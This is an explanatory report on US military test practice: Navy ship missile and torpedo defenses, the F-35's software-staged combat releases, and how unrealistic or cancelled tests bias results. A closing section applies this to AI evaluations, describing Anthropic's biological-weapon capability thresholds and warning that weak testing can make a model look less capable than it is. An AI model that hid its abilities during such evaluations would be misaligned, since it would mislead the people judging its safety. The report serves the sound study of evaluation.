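The Navy also put SeaRAM, a self-contained launcher for Rolling Airframe Missiles, on some Aegis destroyers before any operational test. It fired the weapon from the test ship and the destroyer Porter in 2015 and 2016, but without test plans approved by DOT&E, because SeaRAM was not a formal acquisition program. DOT&E found some capability against cruise missiles but said the trials were too few, and the surrogates too unlike advanced missiles, to measure whether SeaRAM gave the destroyers an adequate defense.

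### The tests Zumwalt did not take

The Navy planned ten events on the test ship for the stealthy destroyer Zumwalt. By the end of fiscal 2020, it had carried out five and canceled the other five. DOT&E cited schedule delays, earlier test results, "or unacceptably low performance predictions." The cancellations included three of the four integrated tests, which collect data for both developmental and operational purposes. The Navy had already conducted the fourth and planned to repeat it.

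Postponing a test that the system will probably fail can be reasonable, because targets and interceptors are expensive and engineers may already know what they need to fix. Testing revealed problems with the way Zumwalt's radar supported its missiles in flight, and the Navy put the program on hold to find the cause. After engineers correct a fault, they still need the hard test to find out whether the correction worked.

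Canceling tests because of poor predicted results also biases the record. Suppose a ship would pass each of five easy tests 80 percent of the time and each of five hard tests 20 percent of the time. The Navy should expect about five successes if it runs all ten, but four out of five if it runs only the easy ones, which makes the same ship appear much better. Readers can correct for this only if they know which tests the Navy dropped and why. The public account of Zumwalt's testing does not link the reasons to individual tests, so the size of the bias is unknown.

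Skipping a test also weakens the simulation, because engineers lose live data from the conditions in which they expect the defense to struggle and most need to check their models. Without the test, nobody finds out whether a pessimistic prediction was wrong. DOT&E said the self-defense program would be inadequate without the remaining events, and suggested using those events' resources for air defense tests on Zumwalt itself. Safety rules would have made the tests on Zumwalt less realistic at short range.

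The Navy finished Zumwalt's simulation runs in May 2025, two months after it deployed Michael Monsoor, another Zumwalt-class ship. The program office had recommended that the Navy's operational testers accredit the simulation. DOT&E was still working with the testers to make sure they used it appropriately, and had too little data to determine whether the class was effective.

### The dispute over an Aegis test ship

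Aegis destroyers defend other ships as well as themselves. In the early 2010s the Navy was planning a new version, Flight III, with a more powerful radar. In May 2013 DOT&E rejected the radar's test plan because it would not adequately test how well the ship could defend itself at short range. The office wanted the tests to use an unmanned ship fitted with the new radar and Aegis.

Nobody disputed the need for safety rules, and the Navy tightened them after a target drone hit the cruiser Chancellorsville during an exercise in November 2013. Subsonic targets had to stay about 1.5 nautical miles from a crewed ship and supersonic ones about 5, and both had to fly past the ship instead of toward it. According to DOT&E, these rules meant the Navy could not use a crewed ship to test eight of the nine cruise missile scenarios in the requirements for an earlier Aegis upgrade. This strengthened the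 case for testing on an unmanned ship.

The Navy's stronger objection was cost. An Aegis test ship would cost about $350 million to build and operate, and would never be used in combat. The test office compared this with more than $55 billion for at least 22 Flight III destroyers, and about $450 billion for the new ships they would help protect over 30 years. The second comparison is exaggerated, since the fate of the whole fleet would not depend on the test ship. The first comparison is more persuasive, because the test ship would cost about $16 million per destroyer and a fault found on it could affect all of them.

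Relying on Evolved Sea Sparrow firings from other ships would have been cheaper, but they were weak evidence of how the interceptor would perform with Aegis. The available results against supersonic surrogates came from ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, which guided the interceptor differently or used different radars, and either difference can change whether the interceptor hits.

The Pentagon's leaders repeatedly sided with the test office. In December 2014 the deputy defense secretary ordered a study of ways to test the ships at sea. In February 2016 he told the Navy to start buying parts for an Aegis test ship and to write a test strategy with DOT&E. DOT&E reported that the Navy set aside the money but did not produce the strategy. In November 2016 he ordered full funding for the ship and its targets. According to DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer/Air and Missile Defense Radar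 (AMDR)/Aegis Combat System*, the Navy complied but later removed all the money. In May 2017 the deputy secretary told the Navy to restore it, but the Navy had not done so when DOT&E wrote its 2017 report.

The problem was still unsolved four years later. Raymond O'Toole, the acting head of the test office, told a Senate subcommittee that an adequate evaluation needed live data, an unmanned ship and accredited simulations. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Anti-Ship Missile Defenses Need Testing* (2021) quotes him as saying that the Navy had no well-defined strategy or funding for any of the three.

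The Navy received its first Flight III destroyer, Jack H. Lucas, in June 2023. According to DOT&E, the Navy expects to finish the ship's initial operational test and accredit the supporting simulation in fiscal 2028.

### The carrier Ford and the fiscal 2025 report

The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford has gone further through the three phases. In 2019 its combat system completed its final developmental test on the unmanned ship, tracking and engaging two surrogate missiles, according to a company announcement carried by Seapower (2019). The next step was to fire interceptors from Ford itself.

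Ford first deployed in May 2023, before its operational test was complete. The Navy planned the live firings for fiscal 2024, but they were delayed until early 2025, when unplanned maintenance prevented them. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Navy had not rescheduled them. The Navy needs the results to validate the simulation that will predict the carrier's performance against the full range of cruise missiles. Fixes for faults that the test office identified in April 2022 also remained mostly unfunded.

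The Navy has some reason to give these tests a lower priority. No other ship has Ford's radar, and the Navy plans to replace it. The next carrier, John F. Kennedy, will have a different radar and a newer version of the combat system, so results from Ford would only partly apply to it. But Ford's crew has to depend on the present equipment until the Navy replaces it.

Kennedy will need its own tests, and the Navy may not have a suitable test ship for them. It expects to retire the present one in fiscal 2029 and has not settled on a replacement. GAO recommended that the Navy decide whether to maintain the capability the ship provides and make a coherent plan for investing in digital testing. The Navy partly agreed with the first recommendation and accepted the second. If simulations improve as the test ship leaves service, engineers will have fewer live firings against which to validate a growing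 number of simulated results.

The surrogates are also still inadequate. The Navy's supersonic target cannot fly the evasive maneuvers or steep dives of some enemy missiles, and both its subsonic and supersonic targets need better electronic jamming equipment. The Navy is working on some of these improvements. It still cannot test against a missile that switches from subsonic to supersonic flight, nearly a decade after DOT&E reported the failure to develop the multi-stage target.

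Simulation has a similar gap. Recent programs for shipboard electronic warfare, which detects and jams enemy radars and missiles, had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated for use in operational tests. A live firing without a realistic target, or a simulation without a validated model of the enemy missile, cannot support a claim about the defense.

### What combat in the Red Sea adds

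From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at ships in and around the Red Sea. American warships shot down many of them, and no Houthi missile is publicly known to have hit an American warship during the campaign, which ended with a ceasefire in May 2025. In January 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship shot it down with its Phalanx gun, the last layer of defense.

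This is strong evidence that Aegis ships and their crews can defeat real missiles over months of operations, sometimes with little warning. It covers conditions that are hard to stage on a test range, including fatigue, civilian traffic and an enemy who chooses when to attack.

The fighting against the Houthis is much weaker evidence about how ships would handle the attacks that the Navy has struggled to test against. The Houthis mostly fired small numbers of weapons at a time, and they are not known to have used multi-stage supersonic cruise missiles. The Navy said in January 2025 that its ships had fired about 200 of their longer-range SM-2 and SM-6 interceptors, but only 20 Evolved Sea Sparrows and SM-3s combined. Most intercepts therefore probably happened before the short-range defenses had to act. The ships that did most of the shooting used Aegis, so their success does not directly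 show how well carriers, amphibious ships or littoral combat ships that use other systems would perform.

Even a perfect record against single missiles would leave doubt about whether a ship could stop several at once. If a ship stopped 30 missiles that arrived one at a time, that record would still be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 90 percent per missile. At that rate, and assuming each interception is independent, the ship would stop all of four simultaneous missiles only about two-thirds of the time. The real campaign is harder to interpret because the Navy has not published a full count of the missiles that were on course to hit a ship.

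The fighting also put friendly aircraft at risk from their own side's air defenses, as Patriot operations had in 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members survived.

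## The anti-torpedo torpedo: tested in quiet water, sent to sea

Between 2014 and 2017 the U.S. Navy deployed five aircraft carriers with a prototype system that could fire small torpedoes at incoming ones. Crews and contractors had tested it mostly in water with easy acoustic conditions, against targets that ran deeper than most enemy torpedoes would. The Navy stopped developing the system in September 2018, after spending more than $700 million on the program, and decided to take it off the carriers. By then no test had shown that the small torpedoes could destroy an enemy torpedo.

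### A rush after the Cheonan

Ships usually defend themselves against torpedoes with decoys. They tow the Navy's Nixie, for example, to attract torpedoes that home on sound. But some Russian torpedoes follow the churned water of a ship's wake, and noisemakers don't divert them, as the naval analyst Norman Friedman explained in USNI News' *Navy Develops Torpedo Killing Torpedo* (2013). Russia has sold several countries, including China, submarines that carry such torpedoes.

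The Surface Ship Torpedo Defense program aimed to destroy incoming torpedoes instead of misleading them. The carrier tows a long array of underwater microphones. Computers filter the sound and alert sailors at consoles on the bridge and in the ship's combat center. An operator decides whether to launch the interceptor, the Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo. It is less than seven inches across and about seven feet long, and it homes in on the torpedo and sets off a small warhead nearby. The Navy also wanted the array to carry active sonar, which sends out pulses and detects their echoes, but that part was not yet ready.

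In March 2010 the South Korean warship Cheonan sank and 46 sailors died. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. The U.S. Navy had been working on torpedo interceptors for years, and according to DOT&E it sped up the work because of the sinking and an urgent request from the Fifth Fleet, which operates around the Middle East. It also decided to protect carriers and supply ships first, instead of starting with destroyers as it had originally planned.

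In its February 2012 budget document, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, the U.S. Navy judged that delivery in fiscal 2018 carried the most acceptable risk. It still planned to put six prototypes on carriers starting in fiscal 2014, and one partial prototype even earlier, to provide "some capability." It argued that its most valuable ships lacked a torpedo defense and that recent events had made the gap more serious.

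### Five interceptors off Virginia

The Navy installed the early prototype on the carrier George H. W. Bush in March 2013. In May the crew, with contractors helping, fired seven interceptors at seven surrogate torpedoes launched from a barge. According to a Navy release in DefenceTalk's *First Carrier Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo Launched* (2013), Captain Moises DelToro, the program manager, said all seven had done what they were built to do and that this "significantly enhances our current capabilities." The result was encouraging, but seven successes in seven attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 65 percent, even in the same easy conditions.

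In November the Navy held a Quick Reaction Assessment, a short test to support fielding the system quickly. Over about 15 hours off the Virginia coast, testers launched six surrogate torpedoes at the Bush, and the crew and contractors fired five interceptors. DOT&E concluded that the warning system had some ability to detect certain types of torpedo. The interceptor could find and home in on some surrogates if the crew aimed it properly.

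The Navy's earlier development tests of the interceptor had focused on predicting how it would perform in the scenarios planned for the assessment. This was a sensible way to avoid wasting a carrier's time, but it meant that both sets of tests left much the same conditions untested.

### How the test differed from the mission

The table compares the November 2013 assessment with the attack the system was supposed to stop. The facts about the test come from DOT&E's reports. DOT&E judged that the easy acoustic conditions may have biased the results upward. The other judgments about bias follow from how the system works.

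| Feature | In the test | In an attack | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | Benign | More difficult water in the expected threat areas | Detection and homing look better |
| Depth | Torpedoes and interceptors ran deep, for safety | Most torpedoes run closer to the surface | Homing and interception look better |
| Torpedo behavior | Mostly unrealistic paths, for safety | Enemy tactics | Probably makes the defense look better |
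| Number of torpedoes | One at a time | Possibly several | Makes the defense look better |
| Sources of false alarms | Few | More, such as passing ships | False alarms look rarer |
| Operators | Crew helped by civilian acoustics specialists | The same arrangement on the first deployments | Fair for those deployments, too favorable for sailors alone |
| Interceptor propulsion | Three electric, two with the combat engine | All with the combat engine | Could go either way |

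The depth restriction removed one of the hardest parts of the task. Near the surface, echoes from the waves and bubbles from ships' wakes can hide a torpedo from sonar. Torpedoes have to operate in that layer to attack a ship, and some find the ship by following its wake. The Navy had a good reason to keep exercise torpedoes away from a carrier's hull, but the restriction left the system untested at the depths where it would most likely be needed.

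The shortage of false alarms matters because real torpedo attacks are rare. If the system gave one false alarm every 15 hours, the crew in the November test would have faced six torpedoes and about one false alarm. At the same rate, a crew that spent 1,000 hours at sea without an attack would face about 67 false alarms and might start to ignore the system. The test was also structured enough that operators could concentrate on detecting torpedoes and firing interceptors. DOT&E said it could not determine the false alarm rate or its effect on the ship's mission.

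The contractors' help was fair in one respect, because the same kind of specialists sailed with the ship, but it made the warning system's automatic detection hard to judge. DOT&E later attributed most of the system's detection and alerting ability to the contractors watching the displays. The evidence therefore supported using the system with those experts aboard, but it was much weaker evidence of what the software or an ordinary crew could do without them.

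Electric interceptors were cheaper to reuse than those with the chemical engine meant for combat. The two versions were otherwise identical, but propulsion determines an interceptor's speed and endurance. If the electric version was slower, the tests could have understated how well the real weapon would catch a torpedo. If it was quieter, its sonar would have detected torpedoes more easily, and the tests could have overstated how well the real weapon would home in on them. The electric shots could still be useful in either case, but they provided no evidence about the combat engine's reliability.

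Together, these differences are fairly strong evidence that the test overstated the system's performance. The Navy had too little data from the harder conditions to tell by how much.

### A fault found after the ship had left

The Bush left for the Middle East in February 2014 with combat-ready interceptors. DOT&E's early fielding report followed in April.

In March, between those two events, the Navy discovered a fault in the device that arms the interceptor's warhead. DOT&E said the fault would significantly reduce the weapon's effectiveness. Engineers developed a fix, but the Navy could not install it in the interceptors already aboard because of safety concerns and the ship's schedule. The Bush carried the faulty interceptors for about eight months, until it returned in November.

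Hitting more surrogates might not have revealed the problem. Even after deployment, the Navy had no way to verify during sea tests that the arming device worked. It later fielded the correction, and explosions on land in August 2015 suggested that it was effective.

No production rule prevented the early deployment. The interceptor was not a formal acquisition program. The Navy had approved development of the warning system in 2011 without a completed master test plan, and the plan was still unfinished in 2017.

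### More carriers, and more than one torpedo

The second assessment, on the carrier Theodore Roosevelt in November 2014, produced even less evidence. Because of poor weather and other problems, the Navy completed only two of four planned events and one of five related contractor events. All the interceptors fired were electric. The new active sonar failed, so the carrier deployed in March 2015 with a system that could only listen.

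That month, DOT&E submitted another early fielding report. In its public summary, the office said the system had not demonstrated an effective capability against realistic torpedo attacks. The Navy still put the system on the Harry S. Truman, which deployed in early fiscal 2016, and then on the Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Nimitz. The Navy's February 2015 budget document, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, called the fielding of prototypes "successful" and added money to speed up a defense against salvos of several torpedoes arriving together.

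In some of the 2015 tests, engineers made the task harder by sending salvos of surrogates at shallower depths. The interceptors hit some and missed others, even in the easier parts of the water. The misses were evidence that earlier successes against single, deeper targets might not carry over, although the tests used experimental software that the Navy did not intend to field.

A July 2016 test at Nanoose Bay in Canada went better. DOT&E reported that, with a highly qualified operator, the system detected a salvo of torpedoes and stopped it with a salvo of interceptors. None of the system's hardware failed. But the scenarios were still highly structured, and the attacking torpedoes did not follow realistic paths. Testers had replaced the carrier with a cargo ship whose hull also sat deep in the water, so the safety limits on depth remained. DOT&E said the Navy could safely collect data near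 the surface without such a ship, and it had been recommending vessels with shallower hulls since fiscal 2014.

The surrogates were another weakness. They were older American torpedoes and training targets, and the Navy had never accredited them as representing any foreign torpedo. In 2016 DOT&E suspected that they were louder than most threats in some circumstances, which would make them easier to detect. A year later, it said they could be noisier or quieter than real threats, because nobody had measured them at the right depths.

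The third assessment took place at Nanoose Bay in October 2017. That May, the U.S. Navy's budget document *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense* (2017) had called it "paramount" for gaining approval to deploy the salvo defense. Unreliable surrogates, test equipment and interceptors kept the Navy from following its test plans. The Navy completed two salvo events and one single-torpedo event, and contractors completed five detection events, including one salvo.

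There were no false alarms, but the surrounding waters were largely clear of other ships. DOT&E said it was unknown whether the interceptors could defend a ship against a salvo. The U.S. Navy reported in its March 2019 budget document, *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, that the salvo software had been "tested" and was in use in the fleet. Both statements can be true, because the software could have been tested without establishing that the interceptors would stop a salvo.

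DOT&E's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*, its final account for fiscal 2018, reported that operators with contractor support had detected torpedoes in "simple and structured scenarios." The interceptor had shown some ability to defeat a torpedo, but its reliability was uncertain and its lethality untested. Warhead tests of an earlier version in 2002 and 2008 had suggested that it should destroy some torpedoes if it exploded close enough. Those tests did not show that a complete interceptor could get that close to a real torpedo and explode at the right moment.

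### What the deployments were worth

The Navy argued that fielding the prototype was better than having no protection, especially against wake-following torpedoes. This was reasonable in 2014 if commanders treated the system as a last resort and did not take greater risks because of it. An interceptor with even a modest chance of success could save a ship with thousands of people aboard.

The system probably gave little protection in practice, however, because it could detect a torpedo only when its array was in the water, and crews on the Roosevelt and Truman rarely deployed the array. DOT&E later found that normal carrier operations had prevented the system's use most of the time. The prototype may also have replaced another defense, since the U.S. Navy's 2019 plan for removing it included reinstalling the carriers' earlier Nixie decoys. If it did, the Navy should have compared the prototype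 with Nixie, but the public test reports contain no such comparison.

The Navy also expected to learn from the deployments. During the first trials on the Bush, Brad Robinson, who worked with the fleet on the system, told Naval Technology that the team was collecting sounds it couldn't collect before. The test office agreed that the deployments of the Bush and Roosevelt helped identify sources of false alarms. A busy sea has sounds that a quiet test range lacks. But engineers still had to test their improvements with torpedoes and sources of false alarms present at the same time. The arrays were also rarely used, so they produced much less data than the engineers had hoped.

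Early fielding also slowed development of a better system. The Navy sent new arrays straight to departing carriers, so the contractor had no complete system to work on. The same limited staff had to build equipment, support the ships and develop the final version. DOT&E estimated that this delayed the full torpedo defense by three to four years. The Navy could have collected much of the same data, with less delay to development, by sending one array to sea to record noise and keeping another for engineers.

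The case for keeping the prototypes at sea weakened in 2016, when the Navy decided to cut the program's planned fiscal 2018 budget from about $81 million to $15 million. The remaining money was mainly to support the five installed systems. Development and government testing would stop after fiscal 2017, so carriers would keep a system with major unanswered questions.

### Taking it off the carriers

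The Navy suspended the remaining development work in September 2018 and planned to restore the carriers to their normal configurations between fiscal 2019 and 2023. James Geurts, the Navy's top acquisition official, told Defense Daily that the system "was not generating the value of the cost." He added that the effort had not been a waste and that the technology could still be useful.

According to The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers*, the system had a high rate of false alarms, but the test office's public reports describe that rate as unresolved. After five years, the Navy still lacked good evidence that the system would work in a realistic attack, and keeping it aboard required money and sailors' time, so the decision to withdraw it did not depend on proof that it would fail.

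Geurts had a point about the technology. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Anti-Torpedo Weapon Rollout*, budget documents for fiscal 2026 include a plan to equip more than 165 ships with a new interceptor that uses technology from the old warning system. Integration and testing would continue through fiscal 2030.

Removing the old system took much longer than deciding to stop work on it, because the Navy had to wait for each carrier's shipyard period. Trevithick (2019) reported in *Sailors On U.S. Navy Carriers Are Still Training* that sailors on the Eisenhower were still loading and firing training interceptors in the summer of 2019 to stay qualified. The schedule later slipped further. HigherGov's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense*, a summary of a later Navy budget, lists fiscal 2025 through 2027 as the period for completing the removal and disposal.

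## The F-35: combat use released by software version

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter whose abilities depend heavily on software. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B, which can land vertically, for the Marine Corps, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. The services released the aircraft for combat in stages between 2015 and 2019, and each software version came with its own weapons and flight limits. The Pentagon waited for tests against dense, modern air defenses before approving full-rate production in March 2024. By the time those tests ended, the U.S. services had already received more than 600 aircraft.

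### What each version allowed

The program called its main packages of software and equipment "blocks." The table shows what each one added and which service first declared it operational. A g is a unit of acceleration, and a fighter that can withstand more g can turn harder.

| Version | Declared operational | What pilots gained | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2B | Marine Corps, July 2015 | First combat use, with two bombs and two air-to-air missiles | Had to avoid serious threats; F-35A held to 7 g, or 3 g with full fuel |
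| Block 3i | Air Force, August 2016 | Much the same abilities on newer computers | Most of the limits of Block 2B |
| Block 3F | Navy, February 2019 | A gun, more types of bomb and missile, weapons under the wings; F-35A rated for 9 g | No tests against the densest defenses until 2023 |
| Block 4 | No new declaration | Improvements through a series of smaller updates | No trials in the accredited simulator as of fiscal 2025 |

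The limits on weapons were easy to enforce, because a pilot cannot fire a missile that the aircraft's software does not support. The limit on threats depended on commanders, because Block 2B did not prevent a pilot from flying toward a modern missile battery. Mission planners had to keep the aircraft away from such batteries.

Block 3F gave each variant a different set of weapons. The F-35A could carry small guided bombs, and the F-35C could carry a glide bomb released from a distance. The F-35B was not cleared for any long-distance weapon during the operational test. According to DOT&E (2024), the test office's final report on Block 3F, faults in the gun's design and installation made it too inaccurate for testers to judge its effect on targets.

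Pilots gained less from Block 3F against a strong enemy than the longer list of weapons suggests. Weapons under the wings make the aircraft easier to see on radar, so a pilot who needs stealth has to carry all weapons inside. In the main trials, F-35s sent to bomb defended targets carried two bombs and two air-to-air missiles, the same number as in 2015.

### Operational, but only with help

The Marines were determined to declare Block 2B operational in 2015, and the program shortened the testing to help them. DOT&E reported that the program eliminated about 840 planned test points in early 2014, roughly four months of work. Gilmore (2015), then director of the test office, told a House subcommittee that the aim was to give early production aircraft a limited combat capability. DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* for fiscal year 2015 records that the program ended developmental flight tests of Block 2B that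 May with known faults remaining.

The weapon tests had also needed a lot of help. Operational testers planned 15 events in which a pilot had to find, identify and attack a target, then check the result. They completed 12, but developmental testers had to intervene in 11 of those, sometimes by making the rules easier, according to *F-35 Still Failing to Impress* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The watchdog group has long criticized the program.

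The Marines also held a demonstration at sea that spring. DOT&E objected to calling it an operational test because the conditions were too unlike combat. In a memo quoted in POGO's *Pentagon Testing Office Calls Foul on F-35B Operational Test*, the office said the event "did not—and could not—demonstrate" that the aircraft was effective in even limited combat.

After the declaration, DOT&E said that Block 2B pilots would need help from others to avoid threats, find targets and control their weapons. The National Interest's *Unready for War* quotes the office's finding that the aircraft's displays showed threats ambiguously and that pilots needed outside sources for accurate target coordinates. POGO's *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy* reports that an F-35A could not use its full 7 g until it had burned nearly half its fuel, which left it vulnerable to a surprise attack.

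The Marines described the same aircraft very differently. In a statement reposted in the forum thread *The Marines seem happy enough with May, OT-1*, they said the F-35B could support ground troops where their existing aircraft would not survive. The Army defended the Sergeant York in a similar way, by comparing it with an older gun. An F-35B could be safer near enemy missiles than a 1980s jet and still need help to fight there.

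The declaration was defensible if "operational" meant able to bomb lightly defended targets with support from other forces. The Marines' first F-35B combat mission, a September 2018 strike in Afghanistan, roughly fit that description because the Taliban had no modern air defenses. The declaration was misleading about the aircraft's readiness for war against a country with such defenses.

The Air Force's declaration a year later reflected little progress in combat ability. *USMC F-35 a dud* (Palmer, 2016), a blog post that reproduces an Aviation Week article, reports that DOT&E expected Block 3i to have most of Block 2B's limits.

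Some early F-35s kept older software as newer versions came out. The Marines assigned F-35Bs with Block 2B software to training and other non-combat work, according to The War Zone's *USMC's Older F-35Bs May Only Be Able To Fly Around A Quarter*. This restriction was sensible given the aircraft's limited abilities, but the Marines had bought them for combat.

### Why open ranges could not supply the hard threats

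The operational test of Block 3F began with cold-weather trials in January 2018. It included 89 missions over real ranges and 75 events in which pilots used live weapons. The test office had three main reasons for not relying on these flights alone to judge how the F-35 would perform against Russian or Chinese defenses.

- **Space and equipment.** The Nevada range used for many of the most important missions measures about 220 by 90 kilometers. Russia advertises a range of up to 400 kilometers for one of its S-400 air defense missiles, so a full engagement would not fit. The test ranges also had too few radar simulators to reproduce the number of signals a pilot would meet in a major war.
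- **Enemy aircraft.** American F-16s and F/A-18s played most of the enemy fighters. In ten valid trials of defense against aircraft, only one included a modern stealth fighter on the enemy side. When testers ran short of enemy aircraft, they let ones that had been "shot down" return to the fight.
- **Safety.** Nobody could fire real missiles at the pilots, so computers calculated who had been hit. The F-35's missile warnings were simulated too, and DOT&E thought they were very probably better than a pilot would get in combat. This sometimes tilted the results in the F-35's favor, by an amount the office could not measure.

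The plan called for groups of four F-35s of the same variant, but breakdowns forced the testers to use a smaller or mixed group in 13 of the 20 trials that combined bombing with attacks on air defenses.

The testers handled one shortage well. When they cut those combined trials from 24 to 20, they dropped trials against easier radars and kept the emphasis on radars outside the frequencies the F-35 can jam.

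### Building and checking the simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment was meant to simulate combat conditions that the test ranges could not reproduce. F-35 pilots sit in realistic cockpits inside domes that display the view outside, while other pilots fly virtual enemy fighters from similar domes. Computers simulate the missile batteries, the weapons, the terrain and friendly aircraft. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) says the simulator let testers stage realistic battles with threats at a density they could not create in the open air.

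The test used 64 simulated trials. In 31, pilots attacked targets protected by air defenses and enemy fighters. In another 11, they defended an area against aircraft, and in the remaining 22, against cruise missiles. The hardest enemy air force, with four modern stealth fighters and two older types, appeared only in the simulator.

Engineers checked the simulation by comparing its F-35 with the real one. Flights over the open ranges and earlier developmental tests showed how well the aircraft's radar and electronic warfare equipment performed once installed. DOT&E said the simulator could not predict this by itself because its models were not detailed enough. But once engineers had matched the models to the flight data, the simulator could show how the equipment would affect the outcome of a large battle. DOT&E considered the simulated outcomes more credible than those from the open ranges.

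This is a good bridging argument because real flights supported one side of the simulated battle. The enemy's side was less certain because it depended on American intelligence about foreign weapons and tactics. DOT&E therefore limited its conclusions to the fairly narrow range of threats and conditions for which it had checked the simulator, and warned that the results "cannot be reliably extrapolated" to more advanced threats. DOT&E's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016) had given the same warning about simulations in general.

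The simulator's aircraft also never broke down, while the real American fleet could fly at least one type of mission only 60 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the variant. Even with the simulator, limits on the cruise missile trials kept testers from assessing that mission from start to finish.

### Four years of waiting

Most of the open-air trials against difficult threats were over by September 2019, but the simulator was not ready. The program had planned to use one that Lockheed was building, but in 2015 it gave the job to the Navy instead. The Navy had to connect a model of the F-35 to a new government facility and then validate the combination. That work lasted until 2023.

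The last steps were rushed. In August 2023 DOT&E allowed the testers to count practice runs as official trials, at the risk of having to discard them if later analysis found problems. The engineers' validation report is dated September 7. DOT&E approved the plan for the official trials the next day, and the testers finished them that month. DOT&E published its report in February 2024, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved full-rate production in March.

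The simulated F-35 ran essentially the software pilots had used when the formal test began in December 2018. By September 2023, the services had been using later versions for years. DOT&E accepted the difference because the updates had added few new abilities. That was reasonable, but it assumed the updates had not made existing ones worse.

### Was the staged release a success?

The Pentagon deserves credit for delaying its decision on full-rate production of the F-35. It had planned to decide around the end of 2019, when it had no good evidence of how the jet would perform against dense modern defenses, and it waited more than four years until it had that evidence. The Navy, by comparison, repeatedly sent ships to sea before it had validated the simulations of the ships' defenses.

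But the wait did little to limit the military's dependence on the aircraft. The law restricted the program to low-rate production until the test was complete, yet Lockheed delivered 134 F-35s to American and foreign buyers in 2019 alone. By September 2023 the United States had about 600, roughly a quarter of the total it planned to buy. All three services had declared the aircraft operational, and canceling it was no longer a realistic option.

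The trials could still influence tactics, later purchases and upgrades. Their value depended partly on the kind of fault they might find. The services can fix a software fault across the fleet with an update, although the update needs testing too. A fault in the airframe or radar would have been much more expensive to fix, because mechanics would have had to modify hundreds of aircraft. The public version of the report omits the results of the simulated battles, so outsiders know that the F-35 faced the hard threats but not how well it did.

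It would have been better to have the simulator ready when the open-air trials ended in 2019, because the Pentagon would then have had the same kind of evidence before it received several hundred F-35s.

### Updates that outran the tests

In 2018 the program began replacing its large blocks with smaller Block 4 updates, which it planned to deliver every six months. DOT&E concluded in February 2024 that the process was "not working as intended." Trying to meet the six-month schedule had delayed new capabilities, because each update tended to disrupt functions that already worked. Unresolved faults kept the program from ever releasing version 30R05. The program later extended the cycle to 12 months.

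Testers ran operational tests of the next two versions, 30R06 and 30R07, only on open-air ranges because the simulator was not ready. Tests of new weapons also fell behind. Testers planned 14 live events with a new small guided bomb on the F-35B, completed one, and deferred the rest to later software. The Marines were already using 30R07 by then.

The delays grew with the following version, 30R08. The table is based on the figures DOT&E gave in its fiscal 2025 report.

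| Version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned abilities included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing 30R08 because it was unstable and had critical faults. They resumed limited testing in October, but full operational missions did not begin until September 2025. During fiscal 2025 the testers reported 17 more faults, six of them in the most serious category. Many of the faults affected functions that had worked in earlier versions.

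A good result with an old version such as 30R02 is therefore only limited evidence about an F-35 running 30R08, as with Patriot's software upgrade. DOT&E saw the broken functions as a sign that the program was retesting existing functions too little after each change.

The testers were right to stop, and the services had not sent 30R08 to combat units by the end of fiscal 2025. But the testers were spending much of their time helping developers find faults in unfinished software, because most of the developers' own test aircraft had already switched to newer computers. The operational testers also need about 12 aircraft to be reasonably sure of having eight ready for a mission, and DOT&E expected them to have too few.

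The newer computers, called Technology Refresh 3, caused a larger backlog. Their first software was supposed to reproduce what the older aircraft could do, but it was so unstable that Lockheed put finished aircraft into storage. The services eventually agreed to accept them with some combat functions switched off. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 F-35s with the new computers, and none of those in American service was ready for combat.

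The simulator has fallen behind the aircraft again. The program planned to have it accredited for 30R08 in fiscal 2027, more than five years after developers first flew that version. After that, the program planned to fund only two more versions of the simulated F-35 under the initial Block 4 contract. Unless it pays for more, later updates could reach pilots without any trials against the dense defenses the simulator was built to reproduce.

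## Biological weapons: ruling out dangerous abilities in AI models

AI companies update their products even faster than the F-35 program does. Anthropic, an American company, released three new Claude models between September 1 and November 9, 2026. Before each release, it had to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A weapons program uses tests to argue that a system can do something difficult. An AI laboratory often has to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, which testers call ruling out an ability. Targets that are too easy make a missile look better than it is, whereas testing that fails to bring out a model's full ability makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

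### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that requires a company to add protections once its model has it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model does for them |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significantly helps them make or obtain, and use, a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage |
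| CB-2 | A well-resourced team without world-leading specialists | Substitutes for those specialists in developing and using a novel weapon |

The thresholds differ in both the user and the weapon. Someone making a known weapon can follow others' work, although the laboratory steps are still hard. A novel weapon requires original research, and few people have the judgment to tell which ideas will work.

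A trained scientist working on a known weapon doesn't fit neatly into either definition, but such people are a real concern. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, it judged that the model gave limited help to people who lacked the ability to make such weapons, but was less certain about people who already had expertise.

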